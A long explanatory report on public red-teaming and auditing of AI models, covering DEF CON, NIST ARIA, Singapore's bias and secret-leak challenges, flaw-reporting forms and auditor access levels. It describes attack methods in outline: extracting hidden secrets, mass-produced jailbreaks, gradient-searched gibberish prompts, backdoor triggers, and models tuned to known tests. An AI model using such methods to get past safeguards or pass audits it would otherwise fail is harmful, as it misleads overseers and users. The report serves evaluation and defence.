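The first large exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written on behalf of the White House science office, which supported the exercise, described it as the first public assessment of its kind. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, supplied models. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, written by one of the organisers, explains that the final agreement kept the models anonymous and delayed disclosure of the findings for six months.

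*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each tester had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 challenges. One was to extract a hidden credit card number, and another was to get false information about the rights of US citizens. The organisers' slides of initial data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 testers, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702. That is an acceptance rate of 42%, but the slides give 45.39%. They also give an average of 3.82 conversations per person, but the totals imply 7.8.

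The organisers published their full report in 2024. According to its summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. People tend to tell a chatbot their preferences and personal details, so they may accidentally steer it towards the answer they want to hear. When testers wrote something aggressive, the models mostly matched its tone without becoming more extreme, and in a few cases they calmed the exchange.

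The report could not show which company's model was safest because the conversations were not labeled with the developers' names. The systems were also not equivalent, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied a model with extra filters. The 42% therefore doesn't describe any product a customer could use. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* noted that the report did not claim to settle how common such failures are.

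The testers' preferences also affected how much evidence each challenge produced. They had 2,350 conversations about the credit card number but only 275 about citizens' rights. The least popular challenge, with 191 conversations, was to show that a model treated majority and minority groups inconsistently because it was overcorrecting for bias. Finding a hidden number probably appeals more to people at a hacking convention, but that doesn't make it a more serious risk.

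AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* acknowledges that single examples can show where to look but are not a proper evaluation. The organisers therefore asked the 2024 testers for full reports on flaws in one open model, OLMo.

### The US government's pilot

In September and October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The non-profit Humane Intelligence, which had helped organise the DEF CON event, recruited the public testers. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report that any US resident aged 18 or over could join, that 457 people enrolled, and that the targets were three language models. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) count seven applications from five organisations across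 the whole pilot, so the public testers may have used only some of them.

The testers tried to make a TV guide reveal spoilers, a meal planner ignore dietary needs, and a travel planner state falsehoods. These harmless failures stood in for serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold. Using stand-ins made it safe to invite the public, but a model that reveals spoilers may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon, because developers train models much harder to refuse requests about weapons.

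ARIA also let NIST compare red teaming with other methods. In its report on the pilot, NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications. Each application was tested with a fixed list of prompts, with red teamers, and with people who used it normally. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. They combine annotators' judgements with the human testers' answers to a questionnaire. NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another.

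| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Red teaming produced the worst score for only one of the three applications. The meal planner did worst on a list of only eight prompts, one of which asked for burgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The TV guide did worst in ordinary use, but many of the questionnaire averages behind that score fall exactly on points of the answer scale, which suggests that very few users answered. The scores are based on too little data to rank the methods, but they do show that an application can get a mild result from red teaming and a bad one from another method.

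NIST's *ARIA Design Document* said the institute planned to release anonymised conversations after each round. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

### The exercise without a report

A second exercise took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the organisers chose testers from the top 30 scorers in the ARIA pilot and divided them into two teams. The teams tested office software and other AI products from four companies for six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for red teaming.

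Around 40 testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The public has never seen the report. One of the people invited confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and hinted at a political reason by pointing out that it was January 2025, when the US administration changed. There is good evidence that the report was never published, but weaker evidence for the motive.

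Without the report, outsiders can't tell whether the 139 findings are different weaknesses or variations on a few, how serious they were, or whether most came from one product, so a customer of any of the four companies learns almost nothing from the number.

### Cultural bias in nine countries

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and Humane Intelligence brought 54 people from nine Asian countries to Singapore to look for cultural bias in language models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), they were experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and the organisers did not expect them to know how to evaluate one.

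The testers helped decide which biases to look for. IMDA started from the categories in a bias benchmark designed for the United States, asked testers for at least ten examples each from their own country, and then had them vote on the most important categories. Indian testers added caste, and South Koreans added physical appearance. Vietnamese testers reported a bias against younger people, because their society gives older people more respect.

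Each country's team tested three of the four models, first in English and then in a regional language. Testers had to behave like ordinary users and avoid hacking techniques. They flagged 2,209 responses, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 as biased. In a follow-up online exercise that December, 308 people from seven countries flagged 3,104 responses, and annotators accepted 1,887.

IMDA concluded that cultural bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use, and pointed out that 86.1% of the successes at the in-person event took only one prompt. But testers earned three points for a success with one prompt, two points with two prompts and one point with three. IMDA chose this scoring because single prompts are easier to turn into a benchmark. The result shows that one prompt was often enough to produce a biased response, but testers had little reason to try longer conversations, where other biases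 might have appeared. They also earned points only when they found bias, so even with ordinary-looking prompts, the exercise can't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

The comparison between languages has a similar problem. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successful attempts and English for 30.6%, which IMDA took as a sign of weaker safeguards outside English. If testers had made a little over twice as many attempts in their own languages as in English, the same split would appear even if the safeguards were equally good. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the figures. The judges also differed. Staff linked to IMDA scored the English responses, and an annotator for each country scored the others.

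The split between categories also partly reflects the scoring rules. Testers earned bonus points for succeeding in several categories, which would have evened out the totals. Gender bias accounted for 26.1% of successes, and the next three categories for 19.0% to 22.8% each. IMDA describes the results as "indicative signals", which seems right. The list of biases that matter in each country is probably more useful than the percentages.

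### Exercises since 2025

In 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a much larger contest, with a prize pool of $171,800. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and about 62,000 succeeded. An automated system judged the attempts, and the institute's staff reviewed participants' appeals.

Singapore held its second challenge in January 2026, with more than 80 testers from 14 countries. They tried to make seven simulated applications leak secret information, in English and in a regional language, and scored by submitting the exact text hidden in each application (IMDA, *Challenge Report*, 2026). Nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful, so the successes are much easier to trust than those of 2024.

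The success rates are harder to interpret. IMDA sorted the attempts into four types. The success rate was higher in the regional languages than in English for two of them (52.54% against 21.59%, and 58.90% against 48.15%), almost the same for a third, and lower for the fourth (26.26% against 37.56%). These figures support IMDA's conclusion that protection outside English is inadequate, but only for some types of attempt. Testers also faced the same seven challenges in both languages, so what they learned in one could have helped them in the other.

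IMDA's descriptions don't always match its numbers. It says that the English applications "consistently prioritised internal safety guardrails" against a type of attempt that succeeded 46.28% of the time. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a shorter IMDA summary, reports that one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract a secret in English, but got it immediately in Khmer with a simple question. This is only one person's experience. Testers also found that the same prompt could leak the secret on one try and not on another, so anyone who tries each prompt only once will miss some faults.

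Some organisers use bias bounties, which pay people for finding bias much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. AI Village hosted the first one before the 2023 exercise. Humane Intelligence's *Insights* lists a bounty on accessibility that ran from 6 October to 7 November 2025, with separate tracks for data and design. People can investigate properly in a month, but not in 50 minutes at a convention. The number of entries still depends on the prize and on who hears about the bounty, so it can't measure how biased a system is.

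### Who took part?

Open enrolment does not produce a representative sample. The ARIA exercise was open to almost every adult in the United States, but people had to hear about it and want to spend time on it. The organisers specifically invited AI researchers, cybersecurity professionals, data scientists and software engineers, along with lawyers, ethicists and policymakers. Although 457 people enrolled, some may have done little testing. Choosing the CAMLIS team from the highest scorers favoured people already good at breaking models.

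DEF CON attracted hackers, although SeedAI, one of the organisers, flew in 220 students from 18 US states. Singapore's first challenge relied most on knowledge of language and culture, but research institutes chose the experts who took part, and a sociologist from a national institute may not notice what a farm worker or a teenager would. For the second challenge, institutes nominated people from AI development and cybersecurity as well as linguistics and sociology.

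Public red-teaming exercises can find real faults, but even a long list from 2,244 testers at a hacking convention may omit the faults that matter most to people who were not there.

### What is the count a share of?

The exercises also divide their successes by very different things.

| Exercise | Successes | Divided by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,702 | 6,384 submissions | 42% |
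| DEF CON 2023 | 2,702 | 17,469 conversations | 15% |
| Singapore 2024, in person | 1,335 | 2,209 flagged responses | 60% |
| Singapore 2024, online | 1,887 | 3,104 flagged responses | 61% |
| Gray Swan 2025 | about 62,000 | 1.8 million attempts | 3.4% |

The DEF CON results describe the same event but differ by a factor of almost three. Testers submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so the 42% mostly measures how often graders agreed with them. The same is true of the Singapore figures. Gray Swan counted every attempt, including failures. Its tasks, testers and systems were also different, so its 3.4% does not mean that models had become much safer since 2023.

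### Instructions affect the result

The 22,500 attacks simulated by Feffer and colleagues suggest how much an organiser's wording could affect the success rate. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% with an explicit definition of harm and 18.7% without one. It was 14.9% for medium-length instructions, 18.0% for short ones and 19.2% for long ones.

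The advantage of very precise instructions over moderately precise ones came entirely from psychological harm, where the rate was 20.7% for the broadest instructions, 16.0% for moderately precise ones and 22.7% for the most precise. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, the rate fell with each increase in precision. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a very dangerous physical harm triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids.

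Switching to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and switching to a different model typically changed them by a factor of about 1.31. Two exercises' results could therefore differ nearly as much from testing different harms as from testing different models.

Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more advanced AI model as the attacker and found the same patterns. An effect on people is plausible because the original instructions came from exercises with human testers, but it is still an inference, and people can ignore instructions, get bored or ask an organiser what they mean. The results on examples and definitions are the least certain because they depend on comparing five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. Attacks generated from the same instructions probably resemble one another, so the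 22,500 attacks provide less evidence than 22,500 independent ones would.

The choice of harms affects what an exercise finds, even if wording has no effect. No country in Singapore's first challenge put disability or sexual orientation among its top three concerns, so neither got its own category. A lack of findings on either would be very little evidence about the models. Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions behind it, and that organisers who consider the exact text too dangerous to publish should at least describe its main features.

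### Who decides that an attempt succeeded?

At a rehearsal for the DEF CON event, held at Howard University in July 2023, one of the organisers could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. AI Village concluded that one person could do the initial sorting, but that final grades needed more than one judge.

NIST's annotators faced similar uncertainty when deciding whether an application had broken its rules, either by releasing something forbidden or by withholding something allowed. Before NIST calibrated the judgements, they recorded 185 violations, 445 cases without one and 111 in which they could not tell. The calibrated set has 49 violations and 218 cases without one. Violations made up 29% of the clear answers in the first set and 18% in the second. Calibration may not explain the whole difference, because the second set is much smaller and may cover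 a different mix of conversations. These figures cover all of NIST's testing, not only the red teaming.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left an automated judge to decide what counted as harmful. (This is a different group from the Wan and colleagues who produced the Transparency Index.)

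They then used eight automated methods from the papers to score the same responses from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One method counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, some use a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, and others use a language model to judge the answer. For one of the two attacks in the study, the first author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand, using rules written in advance.

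The human labels gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too close to call either model safer. Six of the eight automated methods also put the models within one percentage point of each other. But a classifier called HarmBench gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A paper that used only one of these two tools could have called Llama 3 safer or less safe than Llama 2, depending on the tool.

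HarmBench missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Other disagreements had no clear right answer. When Llama 3 responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear, two methods flagged it as violent and two treated it as parody. Even after a judge has scored every answer, the success rate depends on the threshold. On one scale from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

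Some conclusions depend less on the judging method. All eight methods gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses, mostly that the attack had failed. Under every method, the other attack was also far more successful, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A difference that large can remain when the method changes, but a gap of two or three points between models may not.

The human labels come from one person, so they are a reference point and may be wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can program may be able to tell whether harmful code would work, yet accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country. They recommend stating what counts as harm, checking the automated judge against a sample labelled by people, and trying a second judge before claiming that one model is safer.

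### Is it "security theater"?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, an earlier paper by Feffer and colleagues, asked whether red teaming was "security theater", a display that makes people feel safer without making them safer. It noted that the US executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times, although practitioners had no agreed structure or standards for it. A company can choose an easy target, give its testers a narrow brief, keep the results private and still truthfully say it has red-teamed its model. The paper proposed a list of questions about the design of an exercise for organisers to answer and document.

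Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China and found that resistance and inertia within organisations made the work less effective. Some risks to vulnerable users became visible only after a product's release. Drawing on organisational research, Ren and colleagues also warn that companies may focus on following procedure instead of finding real risks. The interviews mostly concern professional work, so they don't show that public exercises have the same problems.

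The charge fits some exercises better than others. CAMLIS produced a number that nobody outside can check, so it gave the public no real assurance, however good the testers' work was. For its first challenge, Singapore published the scoring rules and the guides it gave to testers and annotators, so readers can see that the rules rewarded short prompts. The DEF CON organisers released the conversations without the developers' names, so outsiders can study how chatbots fail but can't hold any company responsible.

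Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence or IMDA, support public exercises, arguing that a company's own red team may know too much about the model, rely on the company's categories of harm, and include too few kinds of people. Singapore's first challenge supports this argument, since its testers added caste and other concerns to the American list. Public exercises can also help small companies that build products on other firms' models and can't afford a red team. They can reveal new categories of harm, but the evidence that they can produce reliable failure rates is weak.

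Some supporters of public red-teaming have other aims. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats public participation partly as a way to make people more aware of how AI systems fail and to prioritise communities' concerns. AI Village valued the chance for people to test models without breaking the companies' terms of service. A student who finds in 50 minutes that a confident-sounding chatbot can get basic arithmetic wrong has learned something useful, even if the judges reject the submission.

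## Do the findings change the product or its documentation?

For a finding to change a product or its documentation, the tester has to write it up and get it to someone who can act on it. That person has to accept it, reproduce it, and make the change. Someone then has to check the change and tell the public. The process can stop at any of these steps. One finding that did lead to a change concerned the Twitter software that cropped a Black man out of a picture. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside researchers and Twitter's own team both confirmed racial bias, and the company stopped using the software for most image previews.

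### Naming companies in public

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) looked at what happened after *Gender Shades* named Microsoft, IBM and Face++. In August 2018 they ran the *Gender Shades* portraits through the three companies' current products. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Error rate | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
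| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

Microsoft, IBM and Face++, the three companies named, had all released new versions, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women. Amazon's product still misclassified nearly a third of them, about the same share as IBM's and Face++'s had a year earlier. The error rates for single groups are fairly rough because the test set included only about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's 1.5% error rate for them represents about four faces.

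The auditors borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security, a procedure in which the finder of a fault tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. They sent the companies the paper, with the names removed, on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the press named them. IBM released its new version 66 days after that, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs about 190 days after the paper was sent.

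The difference between the named and unnamed companies suggests that naming works, but this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Kairos had also discussed *Gender Shades* in public, so the publicity had reached it too. The three named companies might have been collecting more varied training data anyway. Even if the audit caused the updates, the private notice, the press coverage and the embarrassment of appearing beside competitors all came within a few months, so the results can't separate their effects. A better test would measure a larger set of companies privately, choose at random which to name, and retest them all. Auditors would then have to keep quiet about known faults in the unnamed companies' products, which many would refuse to do.

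Amazon's later behaviour somewhat strengthens the case for naming companies. *Actionable Auditing* named Amazon, which then released an update. *Saving Face* (2020) compared several face-analysis tasks and found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested both.

That result also suggests that companies may fix only what an audit has measured. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Companies could also tune a product to the test itself. The auditors had not shared their portraits, but *Gender Shades* contained enough information for anyone to rebuild the collection.

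The retest also corrected IBM's own account of its error rate for darker-skinned women. IBM had repeated the audit on a similar set of faces and published a figure of 3.46%, but it had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Those decisions followed weeks of mass protests against racism in the United States, so it is hard to know how much the audits contributed.

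### A bounty for mistakes in the model card

Most adversarial testing targets a model's behaviour, but the 2024 exercise at DEF CON also targeted the model card. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that develops the open model OLMo, paid participants to show that its documentation was wrong.

The organisers wrote a new card that combined OLMo's benchmark results with statements of what the model was for. They deliberately claimed too much, stating that OLMo supported every common use of a language model while a second model, WildGuard, blocked harmful requests and answers. To win money, a participant had to produce evidence contradicting one of these claims, and the panel then decided whether the card needed changing. Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

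Staff from the institute and from the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged the reports. They asked whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. Every report needed something like a small peer review, so the panel did the quick checks first and sent most submissions back at that stage. The most common problem was that a participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide unsuccessful attempts. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

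Many hackers expected one successful attack to be enough, as it often is with ordinary software. To keep them interested, the panel introduced a $50 bounty for an interesting single prompt alongside a $500 bounty for a systematic failure. Participants then began mass-producing jailbreaks, which are prompts that hide a harmful request from the safeguards. The panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks at the end of the first day.

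One security engineer complained about both the original standard and the later change. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate general failures and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend rewarding single examples, within limits, while making systematic failures the main goal.

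Another participant, who had a background in policy research, read the card more closely and found that its broad claims implied OLMo could give legal advice. The model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel changed the card to exclude legal advice. Another of the institute's documents, which the participants had not seen, already excluded it, so the tester had also exposed a contradiction in the documentation.

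The exercise changed the model card but not, at that point, the model. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of the lawyers who filed court papers citing cases invented by chatbots. They give no evidence for this claim, which holds only if lawyers read the model card. They also expected future versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the jailbreaks participants had found.

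Some of the reports probably reflected the event's setup more than either model. While judging, the panel discovered that WildGuard's settings were looser than intended. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow. Participants did not know this. McGregor and colleagues concluded that documentation should describe the whole system's performance, because small changes in how the parts fit together can affect its safety.

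The OLMo card stated what the model was for, which gave testers something to disprove, much as audit criteria do. A benchmark score, by contrast, shows how a model did on a test without committing the developer to anything. But paying people to disprove a card also gives its writer a reason to claim less next time or to keep adding exclusions. McGregor and colleagues see the weakness in excluding a use only after someone has shown it to be unsafe. The alternative is to list the uses that the developer supports with evidence and treat all others as unsupported. They favour some combination of the two.

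They also advise a developer that can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use. The DEF CON panel coped partly because the hackers had similar interests and mostly attacked the content filter. A broader public would report problems involving medicine, local law or religious custom, and the panel would need people who understood those subjects. A company that can't tell a good answer about medication from a bad one probably shouldn't advertise medical use.

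The institute judged complaints about its own model, and its staff helped write the account of the exercise. It is also unusually open, and it risked little by admitting that OLMo should not give legal advice, far less than a company selling a legal assistant would.

### Finding someone to tell

The OLMo testers could walk over to the developer's table, but someone who finds a flaw at home first has to work out whom to tell. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal the two researchers wrote with 32 others. They argue that many people either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one company, even though a prompt that defeats one model often works on others.

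They propose a standard flaw report. The tester identifies the system, the time and the policy the behaviour violates, describes the flaw, and explains how to reproduce it. If the flaw concerns the model's answers, the tester should also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad answer. Developers would accept anonymous reports, reply to the people who send them, and pay bounties for safety problems as well as security holes. A central body would pass each report to everyone affected, from training data suppliers to app makers, and set a date for telling the public.

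By June 2026 part of this existed as a working demonstration. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and government and security bodies, as well as public databases of AI incidents. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know these channels existed. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53, so someone whose finding affected several companies had to describe it repeatedly in different terms.

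Longer forms don't necessarily collect what developers need. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through the company's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. A developer trying to reproduce a flaw needs to know which of these the tester used, and sometimes in which country, but most forms record little more than the model's name. Recipients said that whether the tester has already made the flaw public strongly affects how urgently they have to act, but only Google's form and that of CERT, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, include a question about this.

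FLARE-AI is a single form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. The first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers to the first two determine which fields appear next. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the tester gets directions to the proper authorities and the process ends, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when it is evidence. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this.

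The tester can download the report or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Several recipients have committed to connecting their own systems to it. Some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

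Longpre and colleagues name several risks. A collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and people could abuse a tool that sends reports to many recipients. Large companies will find it easier than small ones to process reports automatically, and any list of flaw types reflects someone's view of how AI should behave. FLARE-AI avoids part of the first risk by not storing reports. But it doesn't publish them, so a report that goes only to the developer may never reach the public. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. A form also can't protect testers from lawsuits or account bans.

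### What the people making repairs need

Even when a report reaches the people who have to act on it, it can still be useless to them. Park and colleagues showed the combined results of their shopping-assistant audit to four people who work on responsible AI. All four wanted more than a list of failures, but they differed in what they looked at first. One began with the most common type of failure and asked whether the model or a missing content filter was at fault. Another considered severity before frequency. A third looked first for problems with privacy, fairness and company policy, which her team would escalate even if they were rare.

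They also wanted to know what the testers had covered, and one asked who had taken part and which behaviours the broad label "safety" included. Without that information, a developer can't tell whether a category has few failures because the system handles it well or because hardly anyone tested it.

Above all, the developers wanted to repeat an attack after making a repair. For that they need the whole conversation, the tester's goal, the reason the answer counted as a failure, the version of the system, and the failure rate. Suppose a prompt produces a dangerous answer 5% of the time. A developer who changes the system and runs the prompt 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failures even if the change did nothing. If the original rate was 30%, that chance is below 0.1%, so 20 clean runs would be good evidence of an improvement. One screenshot doesn't show how often the prompt failed,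 so the developer can't tell how much 20 clean runs would prove.

When AI helpers do some of the testing, the developer has to track their versions too. If testing finds fewer failures, the product may have improved, or the helper may now be suggesting outdated attacks or missing more failures. One of the four said the job had shifted from doing the red teaming to managing "the red teaming agents". Four people can't represent the whole industry, but their requests for coverage, severity and repeatable steps closely match what the OLMo panel had to get from participants in person.

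### Adding outside results to the record

Even a finding that leads to a repair may never appear beside the developer's own results. Outside tests are published in research papers, on leaderboards and in blog posts, often under different names for the same model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that gathers these results into one record. Readers can use it to look up gaps for individual models and tests, similar to those found in the study of social-impact reporting that Reuel also led.

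The tool combines descriptions of benchmarks, data from test runs and basic facts about models, and links each score to the exact part of the benchmark it came from. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Researchers can see the technical settings, while other readers get plain statements such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each record gives four kinds of information rather than a grade, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of each kind.

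| Information | What a reader can learn | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducibility | Whether the basic settings for repeating the test are available | Leaves out hardware and other causes of varying results |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark have an entry | Shows how much information exists, not whether the test was any good |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | Relies on what evaluators declare about their relationship to the developer |
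| Comparability | Whether reported scores differ by more than 5% | Uses the same threshold for every test and ignores chance |

The last limitation matters most for small tests. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two answers changes the score by almost seven percentage points, so the tool may flag a disagreement that is due only to chance. The provenance label can't reveal undisclosed payments. The collection also overrepresents English-language tests and the largest models.

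For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the threshold. Of all the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. Where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers' contained none.

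Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. The typical benchmark had entries in only about three of the 28 fields, but the tool found a ready-made description to import for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A setting also counts as missing if the developer published it somewhere the tool's sources did not capture. The low figures therefore partly reflect what people have entered into the databases so far, so they are not a pure measure of developers' secrecy.

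Evaluation Cards also organise everything around scores on named benchmarks, which makes it easy to add an outsider's new accuracy figure but harder to record a Hawaiian teacher's objection to a pineapple puzzle or an auditor's discovery that a filter was switched off. Either of those findings might matter more to a customer than another score.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar format, with a confusingly similar name, that leaves more room for such findings. Each model gets a short summary with a section for outside risk assessments, which names the evaluator and links to a report on the exact version tested. The paper also proposes that developers provide a form for challenging a claim, name the team that will answer, and publish the criteria and deadlines for its decisions. If the team confirms a problem, the developer should correct the record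 or test further. This would give outsiders some of the means to challenge a developer's claims that the OLMo testers had for two days in Las Vegas.

Dhar and colleagues filled in an example summary for a version of OLMo 2, the successor to the model that the hackers tested. The summary's section for outside assessments is empty. That may be correct, since the 2024 findings concerned an earlier version, but someone choosing OLMo 2 from this summary would not learn that 495 people had searched its predecessor for flaws, or what they found.

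## How much access does an auditor need, and how much confidence does it buy?

Anyone can download OLMo, the model that the DEF CON testers examined in 2024, and inspect its internals. Auditors of a closed model see only what the developer allows, which limits what they can conclude. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how the company built and runs the system.

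| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | The system treated these pairs of job applicants differently by race | No prompt can make the system give weapon instructions |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | The model came close to answering a request that it refused | Retraining could not bring out a hidden dangerous skill |
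| White-box | The whole model, with freedom to retrain it | A copy retrained to be harmful still failed this biology test | The public product runs this model with its filters on |
| Documents and staff | Records, training data, code, internal test results, interviews | Managers approved the release under the company's own rules | The safeguards will stop an attack that nobody has tried |

Grey-box access can reveal differences in a model's probabilities that don't show up in its answers. Suppose a model that screens job applicants always gives its most likely answer. It puts the chance of "yes" at 90% for one candidate and 60% for an otherwise identical candidate with a different name. Both get a "yes", so a black-box auditor sees equal treatment, while a grey-box auditor sees the gap of 30 percentage points and knows that two slightly weaker applications might get different answers.

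White-box auditors can search for failures systematically. They calculate how each small change to an input would affect the chance of a forbidden output, make the most promising change, and repeat. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. Researchers have found workarounds, but the resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. White-box auditors can also retrain a copy of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

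An auditor with access to the whole model still learns little about how the company uses it. A complete copy of Claude would not have shown that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its feedback platforms. Documents also help auditors decide what to test. If they know which tests the company has already run, they can focus on the gaps, and if they know who rated the model's answers during training, they can look for that group's biases. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found child abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

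### Is black-box access enough?

As far as the public knew in January 2024, developers of leading closed models gave outside auditors black-box access and a few documents, such as model cards. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more possible prompts than anyone could try, so testing can't prove that it has no faults. Testing could miss a backdoor, for example, a fault that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

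Black-box auditors also can't test a system's parts separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. The difference matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. And a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

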